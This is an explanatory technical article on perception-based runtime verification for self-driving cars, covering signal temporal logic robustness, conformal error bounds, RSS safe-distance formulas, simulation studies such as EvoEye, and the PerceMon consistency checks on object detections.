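# Perception-based quantitative runtime verification for autonomous driving and traffic systems

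## How a monitor turns sensor data into a safety margin

Runtime verification uses a program called a monitor to check a running system's observed behaviour against a formally stated requirement. For example, a self-driving car might be required to stay at least 5 m behind the vehicle ahead. Many times a second, the monitor computes the margin by which the car meets or violates this requirement. A gap of 7 m gives a margin of 2 m, and a gap of 4.5 m gives −0.5 m. This margin is called the robustness of the requirement. A positive value means the car meets the requirement, a negative value means it violates it, and the size of the value shows by how much.

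Monitors work from perception output rather than the exact positions of road users. This output is what the sensing software reports, such as each object's bounding box, class, confidence score, track identity, position and speed. Neural networks produce most of it from camera images and lidar scans (lidar measures distance with laser pulses), and they make mistakes. If the software overstates the gap to another road user by 2 m, the safety margin will be 2 m too large.

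### One drive instead of every drive

*A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace, the record of a run so far, and yields a verdict. An online monitor reads the trace as it grows, while an offline monitor reads a finished recording. This definition covers only detection, and the car's response to an alarm is designed separately. *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schwenger, 2020) describes a switch from the regular controller to a much simpler, formally verified one that shuts the system down gracefully.

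Proof before deployment aims to cover every run of a system, including those nobody has yet observed. In theorem proving, people show that a program is correct much as mathematicians prove a theorem. In model checking, a tool examines every execution of a model of the system. Either way, the result holds for the model, and the real implementation may behave a little differently. No practically exact model exists for machines that act in the physical world, and Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues (2018), in *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems*, call complete formal verification of such machines "impossible, if not meaningless".

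Learned perception makes the proof even harder. In *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) note that the networks can have billions of parameters and that the relation between camera images and the state of the world is complex and subject to random disturbance. It is also unclear what to prove about the network alone, since nobody can realistically specify in pixels what a lane marking looks like.

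Testing is closer to monitoring, because both compare actual behaviour with a requirement. According to the activity report *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019), testers create the cases, whereas runtime verification takes them from the running system. A test team can stage the same cut-in at dusk a thousand times, but a monitor can check only the cut-ins that happen. Leucker and Schallhart describe monitoring in a finished product as "testing forever". Its coverage is limited, however, because the monitor examines only one execution.

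However, that execution is the one carrying passengers. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) points out that even if engineers have certified a system as safe with a probability of 0.99, the drive in progress may be among the 1% that are unsafe. The paper illustrates this with a simple random process that satisfies its requirement half the time. Before a run starts, the best estimate of its probability of success is 0.5. After observing the first hundred time steps of a particular run, an observer can predict its outcome with much more confidence.

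Perception is another reason to check safety while the vehicle is on the road. Neural networks lose accuracy on data unlike their training data, and Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, argue that design-stage results therefore carry over poorly to an open environment. They also note that there are no correct labels during deployment, so a monitor cannot compare the perceived gap with the true one.

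### From the scene to the number

Suppose a car is following another in traffic. The camera image loses some information about the scene, because rain, glare or a passing truck can hide the edge needed to determine the true gap. A neural network draws a box around the vehicle ahead and assigns it a class and a confidence. A tracker matches the box to the same vehicle in the previous frame, and further software estimates position and speed. The monitor then calculates with these estimates. A predicate, which is a single inequality on the state, compares the estimated gap with 5 m, and the monitor combines the predicate's values over time into the robustness.

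Errors from the sensor and the perception software carry through to the computed safety margin. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) models this with two rules. The first gives the next physical state from the state $x_t$ at time $t$, the control input and a random disturbance. The second gives the observation $o_t$, such as an image, from $x_t$ and a second source of noise. The monitor receives only $o_t$, although the requirement is about $x_t$.

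Perception errors vary widely in size. A distance estimate may be half a metre off. If the detector misses the vehicle ahead, the software measures the gap to the next vehicle it detects, which may be 40 m further on. The tracker may also swap two vehicles, so that the monitor follows the wrong one for a few frames. A bound in metres works well for small distance errors but poorly for missed detections and swapped vehicles.

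How much of this a monitor can detect depends on what it checks. Schwenger arranges the possible checks on a scale, with examples from aircraft. At the low end, the monitor checks raw readings, such as whether a barometer delivers between 9 and 11 values a second. Further up, it compares sensors with each other, such as the altitude from a sonic altimeter with the altitude from air pressure. At the high end, it checks requirements on the mission itself, and designers mostly assume that the input values are correct. A minimum gap is a requirement of this last type, so a monitor that checks it in the usual way cannot detect a bad distance estimate.

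One remedy is to specify how accurate the estimate must be. Mitra and colleagues describe perception contracts, which are relations between the true state $s$ and the estimate $s_{est}$. The simplest requires $|s - s_{est}|^2 \le r$ for some error limit $r$. Engineers can then prove before deployment that the car is safe as long as perception satisfies the contract. The contract is less useful on the road, because checking it requires the true state. A running monitor's error limit therefore has to come from earlier cases where the true state was known.

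### Signal temporal logic and its arithmetic

*Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on signals over time, such as "the gap stays above 5 m for 4 s". STL formulas are built from predicates of the form $h(x_t) \ge 0$. For a gap $d$ and a minimum of 5 m, $h$ is $d - 5$. Larger formulas combine smaller ones, and each way of combining them has a rule for computing the robustness $\rho$ of the whole from the robustness of its parts.

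| Formula | Meaning | Robustness at time $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| predicate | $h(x_t) \ge 0$ | $h(x_t)$ |
| not $\varphi$ | $\varphi$ is false | $-\rho(\varphi, t)$ |
| $\varphi$ and $\psi$ | both hold | the smaller of $\rho(\varphi, t)$ and $\rho(\psi, t)$ |
| $\varphi$ or $\psi$ | at least one holds | the larger of the two |
| always$_{[a,b]}$ $\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at every moment from $t+a$ to $t+b$ | minimum of $\rho(\varphi, t')$ over that window |
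| eventually$_{[a,b]}$ $\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at some moment in the window | maximum of $\rho(\varphi, t')$ over the window |
| $\varphi$ until$_{[a,b]}$ $\psi$ | $\psi$ comes true in the window, and $\varphi$ holds up to then | maximum, over the moments at which $\psi$ could come true, of the smaller of $\psi$'s robustness there and $\varphi$'s minimum up to there |

*Work-in-Progress* (Jeannin, Chen and colleagues) credits Fainekos and Pappas, and Donzé and Maler, with the modern form of this numerical reading. Both parts of an "and" must hold, so its margin is that of the weaker part. An "or" needs only one part to hold, so it takes the margin of the stronger part. "Always" applies the "and" rule over time, and "eventually" applies the "or" rule over time.

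The robustness of an "always" formula is the minimum over its frames, so one phantom object at 1 m lowers the value to −4 m for every window that contains that frame. When a formula combines a gap in metres with a speed in metres per second, the minimum takes the unit of whichever predicate is closest to violation. Designers have to scale the predicates against each other before such a minimum means much.

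### Looking back and looking ahead

STL's temporal operators "always", "eventually" and "until" have the past-time counterparts "historically", "once" and "since", respectively. The arithmetic is the same, but the window covers past time. Hoxha and colleagues use only past-time formulas because a monitor can compute them from a finite stretch of history, without a forecast. For example, a monitor checking that "the gap was at least 5 m in each of the last four frames" always has all the required data, though the data may be inaccurate.

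When a formula refers to future frames, the monitor may have to give a verdict before it has all the data. Leucker and Schallhart require it to report "true" or "false" only if no continuation of the run could change the verdict, and to do so as soon as that is the case. Until then, it reports a third verdict, "inconclusive". *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic (2015)* applies the same idea to robustness. Instead of one robustness value, the monitor keeps an interval of all the values that the rest of the signal could still produce. Suppose the gap must be at least 5 m in four successive frames, and the first gap is 12 m. The robustness can then be at most 7 m, and since a gap cannot fall below zero, it is at least −5 m. A second gap of 9 m narrows the interval to between −5 m and 4 m, and a third of 7 m narrows it to between −5 m and 2 m. If the fourth gap is 8 m, the robustness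 is exactly 2 m.

Predictive monitoring aims to warn the driver before the gap to another vehicle closes, because an alarm after that is of little help. A model forecasts the next states from those observed so far, and the monitor evaluates the formula on the observed and forecast states together. Lindemann and colleagues forecast with recurrent neural networks and bound the forecasting error statistically. Their method assumes that the states up to the present are known exactly, which is not true in a car that measures its surroundings by camera. A predictive monitor in such a car must allow for error in both where the other vehicle is and where it will be.

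### A worked example

Suppose a detector reports gaps of 12, 9, 7 and 8 m in four successive frames, but may overstate the gap by up to 2.5 m in any frame. The requirement is a gap of at least 5 m in all four.

| Frame | Perceived gap | Predicate value | Smallest possible true gap | Predicate value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 m | 7 m | 9.5 m | 4.5 m |
| 2 | 9 m | 4 m | 6.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 3 | 7 m | 2 m | 4.5 m | −0.5 m |
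| 4 | 8 m | 3 m | 5.5 m | 0.5 m |
| Minimum | | **2 m** | | **−0.5 m** |

If the sensor data are taken at face value, the requirement holds with 2 m to spare. After allowing for the error, the certified lower bound is −0.5 m, which means that the true robustness is at least −0.5 m with a stated probability.

Subtracting 2.5 m from the final 2 m gives the same −0.5 m because minimum and maximum have two properties. First, if every input goes down, the output cannot go up, so lower bounds on the predicates yield a lower bound on the whole formula. Second, if no input moves by more than 2.5 m, neither does the output, however many frames the window contains. Hoxha and colleagues build their certificates on these two properties. A sum lacks the second property, since errors of 2.5 m in each of four frames could add up to 10 m. Negation breaks the first property because it turns a lower bound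 into an upper bound, so Lindemann and colleagues first rewrite their formulas to remove all negations.

The monitors of Hoxha and colleagues return "safe" when the certified lower bound is at least zero and "uncertain" otherwise, so the verdict at −0.5 m is "uncertain". The true gap in the third frame is at least 4.5 m and may well be 7 m, so the requirement may still be met. A verdict of "violated" would require a limit on how far the detector can understate the gap. If that limit were 1 m, a perceived gap below 4 m would prove a violation, but none of the four values is close to that.

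In *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) gives the general principle that a monitor should output "true" only if the property holds in every execution compatible with what the observer has seen, "false" only if it fails in all of them, and "?" otherwise. A monitor can output "?" because the verdict depends on events that have not happened yet. In the gap example, it outputs "?" because the camera data is imperfect, and waiting will not improve the data from those four frames.

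A monitor that always reported "uncertain" would never be wrong, but it would be useless. With an error limit of 2 m instead of 2.5 m, the same four frames would have given a bound of exactly zero and the verdict "safe". The monitor's usefulness therefore depends heavily on how tight the limit is and where it comes from.

### Where the error limit comes from

Engineers usually cannot derive such a limit for a neural network from first principles. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, uses past prediction errors to calculate an error bound for the next case. In a variant called split conformal prediction, engineers keep some recorded cases with known true values out of training and use them as calibration data. A simulator provides the true values for free, but obtaining them on real roads is more expensive because it requires instrumented vehicles.

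For each calibration case the engineers compute a nonconformity score, the error measure to which they apply the method. In the gap example this is the amount by which the detector overstated the gap. Understatement does no harm to a lower bound and counts as zero. They then choose a failure probability $\delta$, the permitted chance that the bound does not hold (some papers write $\alpha$), sort the $n$ scores from smallest to largest, and take the score at position

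$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 scores and $\delta = 0.1$ this is $20 \times 0.9 = 18$, so the 18th smallest score becomes the error bound.

The formula works because, if nothing distinguishes the new case from the 19 calibration cases, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. In 18 of those places, it is no larger than the 18th-smallest calibration error, so the bound holds with a probability of at least 18/20, or 90%. This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the error distribution or the inner workings of the detector, so even a poor detector gets a valid bound, though a wide one.

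Small values of $\delta$ need a lot of data. When the position in the formula exceeds $n$, the only valid bound is infinite. For $\delta = 0.01$ this happens with fewer than 99 calibration cases, and for $\delta = 0.001$ with fewer than 999.

The definition of a case also matters. Successive frames of one drive resemble each other, and a detector that misjudges a truck in one frame will probably misjudge it in the next, so 1,000 frames from a single drive do not count as 1,000 independent cases. Hoxha and colleagues therefore use one score per recorded episode. If that score is the largest error in the episode, the resulting bound holds for all its frames at once, as required for "in any frame" in the example. For predicted states, Lindemann and colleagues describe another method, which bounds each time step separately and divides $\delta$ by the number of steps. With four steps and $\delta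 = 0.1$, each step gets 0.025, and the smallest usable calibration set grows from 9 cases to 39.

Suppose the 18th of 19 sorted scores is 2.5 m and the 19th is 40 m because the detector missed the car ahead on one drive. The bound is still 2.5 m. Conformal prediction limits how often the error exceeds the bound but not how large that error can be, and the size of the error matters for collisions.

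The 90% is an average over all drives and over the random choice of calibration data, a property known as marginal coverage (coverage is the share of cases in which the bound holds). If 80% of drives take place by day, with 95% coverage, and 20% by night, with 70% coverage, the average is still 90% and the guarantee holds. The guarantee also limits false "safe" verdicts to 10% of all drives, not 10% of "safe" verdicts. If the monitor reports "safe" on only 20% of drives, up to half of those verdicts could be wrong without violating the guarantee.

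### When the road differs from the recordings

The ranking argument assumes that the calibration and deployment cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, and Lindemann and colleagues assume such draws. Hoxha and colleagues require only that whole episodes are exchangeable.

Distribution shift is a difference between the probability distribution of deployment cases and that of the calibration or training cases. It can occur when a team calibrates in a dry summer and the car drives in November, or when a supplier changes the camera. The monitor itself can cause a shift, because a car that brakes at every alarm produces different drives from the ones engineers recorded before installing it. After a shift, the monitor still subtracts the 18th score, 2.5 m, but the 90% guarantee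 no longer applies. If the shift is limited in size, some methods can widen the bound enough to restore the guarantee.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, use "no distribution shift" as an example of an assumption that lets a result about a model and its data apply to a real vehicle on the road. They collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance. Safety was the most common guarantee in those papers, yet sensing and perception made up only 8.5% of the labels they attached to the assumptions. They note that some assumptions about sensing and perception are probably hidden inside broader modelling assumptions. Even so, readers of this literature will often have to work out for themselves what a guarantee assumes about the cameras.

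A margin of 2 m on a monitor's display is hard to interpret by itself. For any monitor of this type, it helps to know whether the number is a distance, a time to collision or a measure of disagreement between sensors, and whether it is an estimate or a certified lower bound. It also helps to know what the designers assumed about the sensor input and what happens when that input changes. The monitor may widen the bound, warn the car, or give a wrong number with no visible sign of the error.

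## Monitoring the distance to other vehicles: cruise control and cut-ins in simulation

Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a set speed and slows it when the vehicle ahead gets too close. *Runtime Verification of Autonomous Driving Systems in CARLA* (Zapridou, Bartocci and Katsaros, 2020) builds such a system in the CARLA driving simulator and monitors it as it drives. The monitor uses the RTAMT software library to compute robustness, the signed margin by which the car meets or violates a requirement.

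### Cruise control in CARLA

*RTAMT* (Ničković and Yamaguchi, 2020) presents a library that automatically generates a monitor from an STL formula written as text. If the formula refers to the future, the library delays the result until the data arrive, so a requirement on the next 4 s gets its value 4 s late. Computing time is rarely a problem. One update of an "always" formula over 10,000 samples took 0.8 ms in the C++ version and 29 ms in Python. At the 20 time steps per second used in the CARLA study, 10,000 samples cover more than eight minutes of driving.

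The main requirement in the study was

$$R := d - SD > 0,$$

where $d$ is the distance to the vehicle ahead and $SD$ is a safe distance that depends on both cars' speeds. Its formula comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model of careful driving that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed at the company Mobileye. The formula assumes a bad case. The lead car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the following car speeds up during its response time and then brakes at a modest rate until it stops. The safe distance is the smallest gap that still prevents a collision:

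$$SD = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho\, a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right\}$$

The first two terms give the distance the following car covers during its response time. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the lead car's braking distance.

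| Symbol | Meaning | CARLA study | Worked example below |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v_r$ | speed of the following (rear) car | varies | 20 m/s |
| $v_f$ | speed of the lead (front) car | varies | 20 m/s |
| $\rho$ | response time of the following car | 0.05 s | 0.5 s |
| $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ | its highest acceleration during the response time | 5.4 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ | the least braking it applies afterwards | 2.9 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
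| $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ | the hardest braking of the lead car | 9.8 m/s² | 8 m/s² |

The response time of 0.05 s in the CARLA study is one simulation step. With both cars at 10 m/s, it gives a safe distance of 13.6 m. A response time of 0.5 s, which allows some time for a camera, a neural network and a tracker to run, would give 28.4 m.

Zapridou and colleagues used the monitor to compare two settings of the throttle and brake controller. With the first setting, the car strongly violated $R$ when it stopped at the second traffic light, and the violation lasted for more than 300 steps, or 15 s. With the second, it violated $R$ slightly at the same point and soon recovered. The long violation is a little puzzling because the formula gives a safe distance of about 2 cm for two stationary cars. Either the car was almost touching the one ahead or the distance reading was wrong, and the paper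 does not say which.

Two further requirements concern how smoothly the car follows. With $h$ for the host car and $p$ for the preceding one, they are

$$R_1 := v_p - v_h < c \;\lor\; d > r \;\lor\; \textit{stopped}_h$$

$$R_2 := a_h \ge G \;\lor\; \text{historically}_{[0,t]}\,(a_p < G)$$

Under $R_1$, the preceding car should not pull away from the host car at more than $c$ = 1.5 m/s, unless it is beyond the range $r$ at which cruise control reacts or the host car has slowed for a stop sign or red light. $R_2$ sets a lower limit $G$ on the host car's acceleration, except when the preceding car has been braking hard. The host car violated $R_1$ after stop signs and when lights turned green, because the preceding car had already moved off. Zapridou and colleagues regard this as ordinary driving. The host car met $R_2$ throughout, though at times only narrowly.

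All of these values came from the simulator rather than from perception. The distance came from CARLA's obstacle detector, which uses no camera or neural network. According to CARLA's *Sensors reference*, the detector projects a capsule-shaped volume ahead of the car and returns the distance to the simulated objects it hits. The speeds came from functions that read the simulator's state. The simulator also paused at every step while the monitor did its calculations, whereas real traffic would keep moving. The study therefore shows that an STL monitor can expose a badly tuned controller when the positions and speeds are known exactly, but it does not show how the margin behaves when they are uncertain.

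### A speed error of 2 m/s

An older measure of danger is time-to-collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. If a car is 30 m behind another and closing at 10 m/s, the time-to-collision is 3 s. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann et al., 2026) points out that the measure assumes constant speeds and can therefore underestimate the risk when a driver brakes or accelerates. Two cars travelling 5 m apart at 20 m/s have an infinite time-to-collision, although the second driver could hardly avoid a crash if the first braked hard.

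RSS allows for that braking. With the values in the last column of the table, the safe distance is

$$10 + 0.375 + 57.8 - 25 \approx 43.2 \text{ m}.$$

Now suppose perception reports the lead car's speed as 22 m/s when it is actually 20 m/s. The last term grows from 25 to 30.25 m and the safe distance falls to about 37.9 m, so the monitor overstates the safety margin by about 5 m. If the true gap is 40 m, the following car is 3.2 m too close, but the monitor reports a margin of 2.1 m.

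Overstating the lead car's speed shortens the safe distance more at higher speeds. Each extra 1 m/s in the reported speed takes off about 2.5 m around 20 m/s and 3.75 m around 30 m/s. If a tracker overstates both the gap and the lead car's speed, as it might when it matches a box to the wrong vehicle, the two errors add up.

A missed vehicle is worse, because the formula then lacks both the gap and the lead vehicle's speed. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) makes this point about the first RSS rule, which is not to hit anyone from behind. Perception errors can last many seconds. In real driving data, Kaul and colleagues found a vehicle almost directly ahead that the detector BEVFusion missed for about 16 s. At the worst moment, avoiding it would have required braking at 2.4 m/s². They also found a phantom vehicle that the tracker AB3DMOT reported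 20 to 25 m ahead for 19 s. Its time-to-collision was between 3 and 7 s, so a monitor could have raised a false alarm.

### What the RSS proof assumes

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which responds properly whenever the gap becomes unsafe will never hit the car in front, as long as the car in front does not reverse or brake harder than $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms with a computer-checked proof that no collisions occur. Both proofs assume the positions and speeds are known.

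The model's parameters are assumptions too. The following car cannot determine how hard the lead car can brake. To be safe in every case, it would have to leave enough room for the lead car stopping instantly, which in the example raises the safe distance from 43.2 to 68.2 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that this would prevent normal traffic flow and want regulators to set reasonable values.

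Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, also found a gap in the formula. It compares only where the two cars stop, so it can miss a collision before then if the following car brakes harder. For example, if a car at 30 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² behind one at 20 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s², with no response time, the formula gives a safe distance of 6.25 m, but the cars come 12.5 m closer together before their speeds match. Koopman and colleagues add a term for this case and list conditions that affect braking, such as ice, slopes, curves and worn brakes. They also warn that uncertain measurements undermine any formal proof of safety for a real vehicle.

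Several later methods try to build the perception error into the calculation. *VLM-CASE* (2026) adds an extra following distance of

$$(d_0 + \tau v)(1 - o_f)^{\alpha},$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $o_f$ is a score for forward visibility, and $d_0$, $\tau$ and $\alpha$ are constants. In perfect visibility the extra distance is zero. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a visibility score of 0.9 already adds about a third of the maximum. This helps in fog, but an error of 2 m/s on a clear day gets no allowance.

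*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) replaces the perceived state with the riskiest one that the known error limits allow. If the reported speed can be off by 2 m/s either way, a reading of 22 m/s means the true speed is between 20 and 24 m/s. The method would use 20 m/s, which again gives a safe distance of 43.2 m. The paper proves that this keeps the system safe as long as the real errors stay within the limits.

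*SENTIL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) instead calculates a probability. It fits a model of sensor noise to pairs of true and measured values. For each new reading, it samples many plausible true values, computes the robustness for each, and reports the share of robustness values that are positive. By the paper's formula, about 18,400 samples are enough to estimate this probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. More samples reduce only the sampling error, so a noise model fitted in dry weather can still produce a precise but inaccurate probability in other weather.

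All three methods work only on detected vehicles, so none of them would have helped with the vehicle that BEVFusion missed for 16 s.

### Cut-ins and the proper response

When another driver cuts in, the gap can instantly become unsafe through no fault of the car behind. This violates the requirement $R$. RSS itself is more lenient and requires only that the car behind then respond properly.

Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos (2020), in *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules*, wrote this response as STL formulas for highway driving. When the gap ahead is unsafe, the car may not exceed a set acceleration during the response time $\rho$. After that it must brake by at least $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ until the situation is safe again. The monitored trajectories again came from a simulator, with one controlled car and two others that manoeuvred at random. The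 authors used the formulas to pick out the tests in which the controlled car itself had responded badly, which a plain collision check can't do.

### EvoEye

*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) connects CARLA to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, and has Apollo process the raw data from simulated sensors. The monitor's input therefore includes Apollo's perception errors. Many earlier test set-ups gave the driving software the true positions of other vehicles.

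The monitor, called FusionMonitor, takes its inputs from four Apollo modules:

- perception: the positions, headings and speeds of detected obstacles
- prediction: the paths Apollo expects those obstacles to take
- planning: the path Apollo intends to drive
- control: the steering, throttle and brake commands

A small neural network encodes each module's output, and another combines the four results into a description of the current frame. A final network takes the last ten of these descriptions as input and produces a risk score between 0 and 1 for a collision within the next 3 s. The model has only about 35,000 parameters and takes 6.26 ms per prediction on an ordinary processor. Unlike robustness, the score has no physical unit, and it is an estimate with no certified bound.

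Cheng and colleagues tested it in two types of scenario. In the highway cut-in, six other vehicles change lanes, overtake and brake suddenly, and 20 adjustable parameters set their positions, speeds and timing. In the unprotected intersection, which has 10 parameters, five vehicles turn or cross in front of the car. The test sets contained 100 cut-in scenarios, 25 of which ended in a collision, and 177 intersection scenarios, 92 of which did. They used the simulator's true state to label a frame as unsafe if a collision followed within 3 s.

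The evaluation compared FusionMonitor with time-to-collision and RSS, both calculated from Apollo's perception output, and with SelfOracle, a monitor from *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) that raises an alarm when camera images look unfamiliar. Each monitor's alarm threshold was set on safe drives, with a target of false alarms in 5% of safe frames.

| Monitor | Cut-in: unsafe frames detected | Cut-in: alarms that were correct | Intersection: unsafe frames detected | Intersection: alarms that were correct |
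|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision | 23.1% | 12.9% | 21.6% | 32.5% |
| RSS | 31.8% | 15.9% | 26.9% | 37.0% |
| SelfOracle | 30.6% | 16.0% | 52.5% | 49.6% |
| FusionMonitor | 47.0% | 20.4% | 76.3% | 56.3% |

FusionMonitor did best in every column, but on the highway it still missed more than half of the unsafe frames, and about four out of five of its alarms were false. Only 2.7% of the frames in that test set were unsafe, so even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct ones. With a stricter target of 1%, FusionMonitor detected 17.6% of the unsafe frames in the cut-in scenarios and 54.3% at the intersection, while time-to-collision detected none in the cut-in scenarios and 1.6% at the intersection.

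A car that brakes at every alarm would be unpleasant to ride in, so the number of successive alarms required before a warning also matters. When one alarm was enough, SelfOracle caught 97.3% of the highway collisions at the 5% setting and FusionMonitor caught 81.3%. When ten in a row were required, they caught 12.0% and 34.7%. With three in a row, FusionMonitor warned an average of 2.3 s before the collision in the highway scenarios, and SelfOracle 1.1 s. Both are shorter than the 2.5 s that a car travelling at 20 m/s needs to stop when braking at 8 m/s². Cheng and colleagues took their 3 s horizon from research on seat-belt tensioners and note that it may not leave enough time to intervene.

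The experiment can't show that perception errors caused RSS's poor results in the table. Cheng and colleagues suggest that inaccurate perceived states may have contributed, along with the fact that safe and unsafe traffic can look alike just before a cut-in. Running RSS again on the simulator's true states would have separated the two causes, but they report no such run. The comparison also favours FusionMonitor because it learned from scenarios drawn at random from the same parameter ranges as the test and was trained to predict collisions. RSS instead marks situations that call for a response, and a good response will often resolve them.

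FusionMonitor's four inputs are also less independent than they look. If Apollo's perception misses a car, that car is absent from the predicted paths, and Apollo plans and steers as if the road were clear. The planning and control signals are still informative in other cases, probably because they show when Apollo has difficulty handling a hazard it has detected. On the highway, a version of the monitor that used only these two signals ranked a random unsafe frame above a random safe one 85.4% of the time, slightly better than the 83.1% for perception and prediction together. The published results do not separate collisions that followed a missed vehicle from the rest, so it is unclear how well the monitor handles those cases.

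### Updating the monitor from simulation

EvoEye's other component, BlindSpotEvolver, searches for scenarios in which the monitor is wrong. For each simulated drive, it averages the difference between the risk score and the true label (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe) over all frames. It then picks an earlier scenario at random and either alters its parameters slightly or draws a new set. A slight change is more likely when the errors among similar scenarios are large or uneven, and less likely when many similar scenarios have already been simulated. After every ten new simulations, it retrains the monitor on all the data collected so far. The experiments ran for five rounds, producing 50 new scenarios.

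On the highway, this raised the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, from 28.4% to 32.7% at the 5% setting. Adding the same number of randomly chosen scenarios raised it to 31.3%, so about two thirds of the gain came from having more data. At the intersection, the score rose only from 64.8% to 64.9%. The gains were larger on a "hard set" of collisions, where the highway F1 score rose from 36.5% to 52.1%. Cheng and colleagues chose these collisions because the original monitor had missed them, so some improvement was to be expected. However, random scenarios raised the score to only 40.7%, so the targeted search did help.

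The search can address distribution shift only within its 20 parameters, which describe the movements of other vehicles. If the training data included few late, fast cut-ins, the search could find and fill that gap, because speed and timing are among the parameters. It can't find weaknesses involving a dirty lens, a new camera model or an unusual trailer, because no parameter describes them.

Engineers could add weather and sensor faults to the list, but the simulated versions would have to cause the same perception errors as the real ones. If Apollo detects every simulated trailer but misses some real ones, the monitor will learn that trailers are harmless. Updating the monitor for this kind of shift therefore depends on the simulator's accuracy. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that simulation can't fully reproduce real sensors and traffic, and that the monitor still needs testing on data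 from real vehicles. They also make clear that "self-evolving" refers to retraining before deployment. On the road, the model stays fixed, so it would not adapt to a change in conditions.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued in 2017 that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving software itself. A simulator may predict the accident rate of one version correctly and still fail on the next, because the new version occasionally confuses human drivers by doing something odd and the simulator does not model their confusion. A monitor that can apply the brakes changes the car's behaviour in this way. Their target was an error below one in a billion per hour, but a monitor that only has to beat a simple distance rule could be useful with a much less accurate simulator. Someone would still have to measure the simulator's error, for instance by running the monitor in real cars without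 letting it intervene and comparing its false alarms and misses with those in simulation.

Because the search collects difficult scenarios, the retrained monitor was trained on far more of them than occur in a normal week of driving, so a risk score of 0.3 need not correspond to a 30% chance of a collision. Engineers also could not reuse the collected scenarios to calibrate a conformal bound, because those scenarios are not exchangeable with ordinary drives.

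## Checking object detections for consistency over time: PerceMon

Time-to-collision and the RSS safe distance are both calculated from a list of detected vehicles, so neither can reveal a vehicle missing from that list. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a monitor that checks the list itself for detections that are inconsistent from one camera frame to the next, such as a pedestrian who suddenly appears in the middle of the image or a bounding box that jumps sideways. Unlike the usual accuracy measures for detectors, this check doesn't need people to label each frame, so it can also run while the vehicle is driving.

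### Object lists and signal temporal logic

STL formulas refer to a fixed set of signals, such as the gap to the vehicle ahead, which has a value at every moment. A detector instead produces a list of objects for each frame, and the number of objects can vary between frames. Each entry combines numbers, such as the confidence and the corners of the box, with a class and a track identity, which are not quantities.

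Engineers could reserve signals for a fixed number of objects, such as 20. They would then have to fill unused signals with dummy values and repeat every condition 20 times, and the monitor could not check a 21st object. A requirement such as "every pedestrian in this frame was also in the last one" would be even harder to express, because the same pedestrian may be third in one frame's list and fifth in the next.

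*Evaluating Perception Systems for Autonomous Vehicles Using Quality Temporal Logic* (Dokhanchi, Amor and colleagues, 2018) introduced Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) to solve this problem. TQTL adds the phrases "for all objects in the frame" and "there is an object in the frame", and functions that look up an object's class and confidence. A formula can also store the time of a frame and refer back to it, so it can compare the same object in two frames. Skysong Innovations, Arizona State University's technology-transfer company, gives the example that if the detector reports a cyclist with a confidence above 70%, the confidence should not fall below 60% in the next five frames.

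TQTL formulas have a numerical robustness, as STL formulas do. "For all" takes the minimum over the objects in the frame, and "there is" takes the maximum. Suppose a detector reports three pedestrians with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the requirement is a confidence above 0.6. The margins are 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, so the robustness is −0.2 for "all pedestrians" and 0.3 for "at least one pedestrian". These margins are in units of detector confidence, so they do not measure the car's safety margin in metres.

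TQTL has no operations on the boxes as regions of the image, so a formula cannot require two boxes to overlap. Two later logics add this:

| Logic | What it adds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TQTL (2018) | any number of objects per frame, with identities, classes and confidences | number |
| Spatio-temporal Quality Logic, STQL (2021) | boxes as regions, with their overlap and area | true or false |
| Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic, STPL (2022) | regions combined over several frames, in two or three dimensions | true or false |

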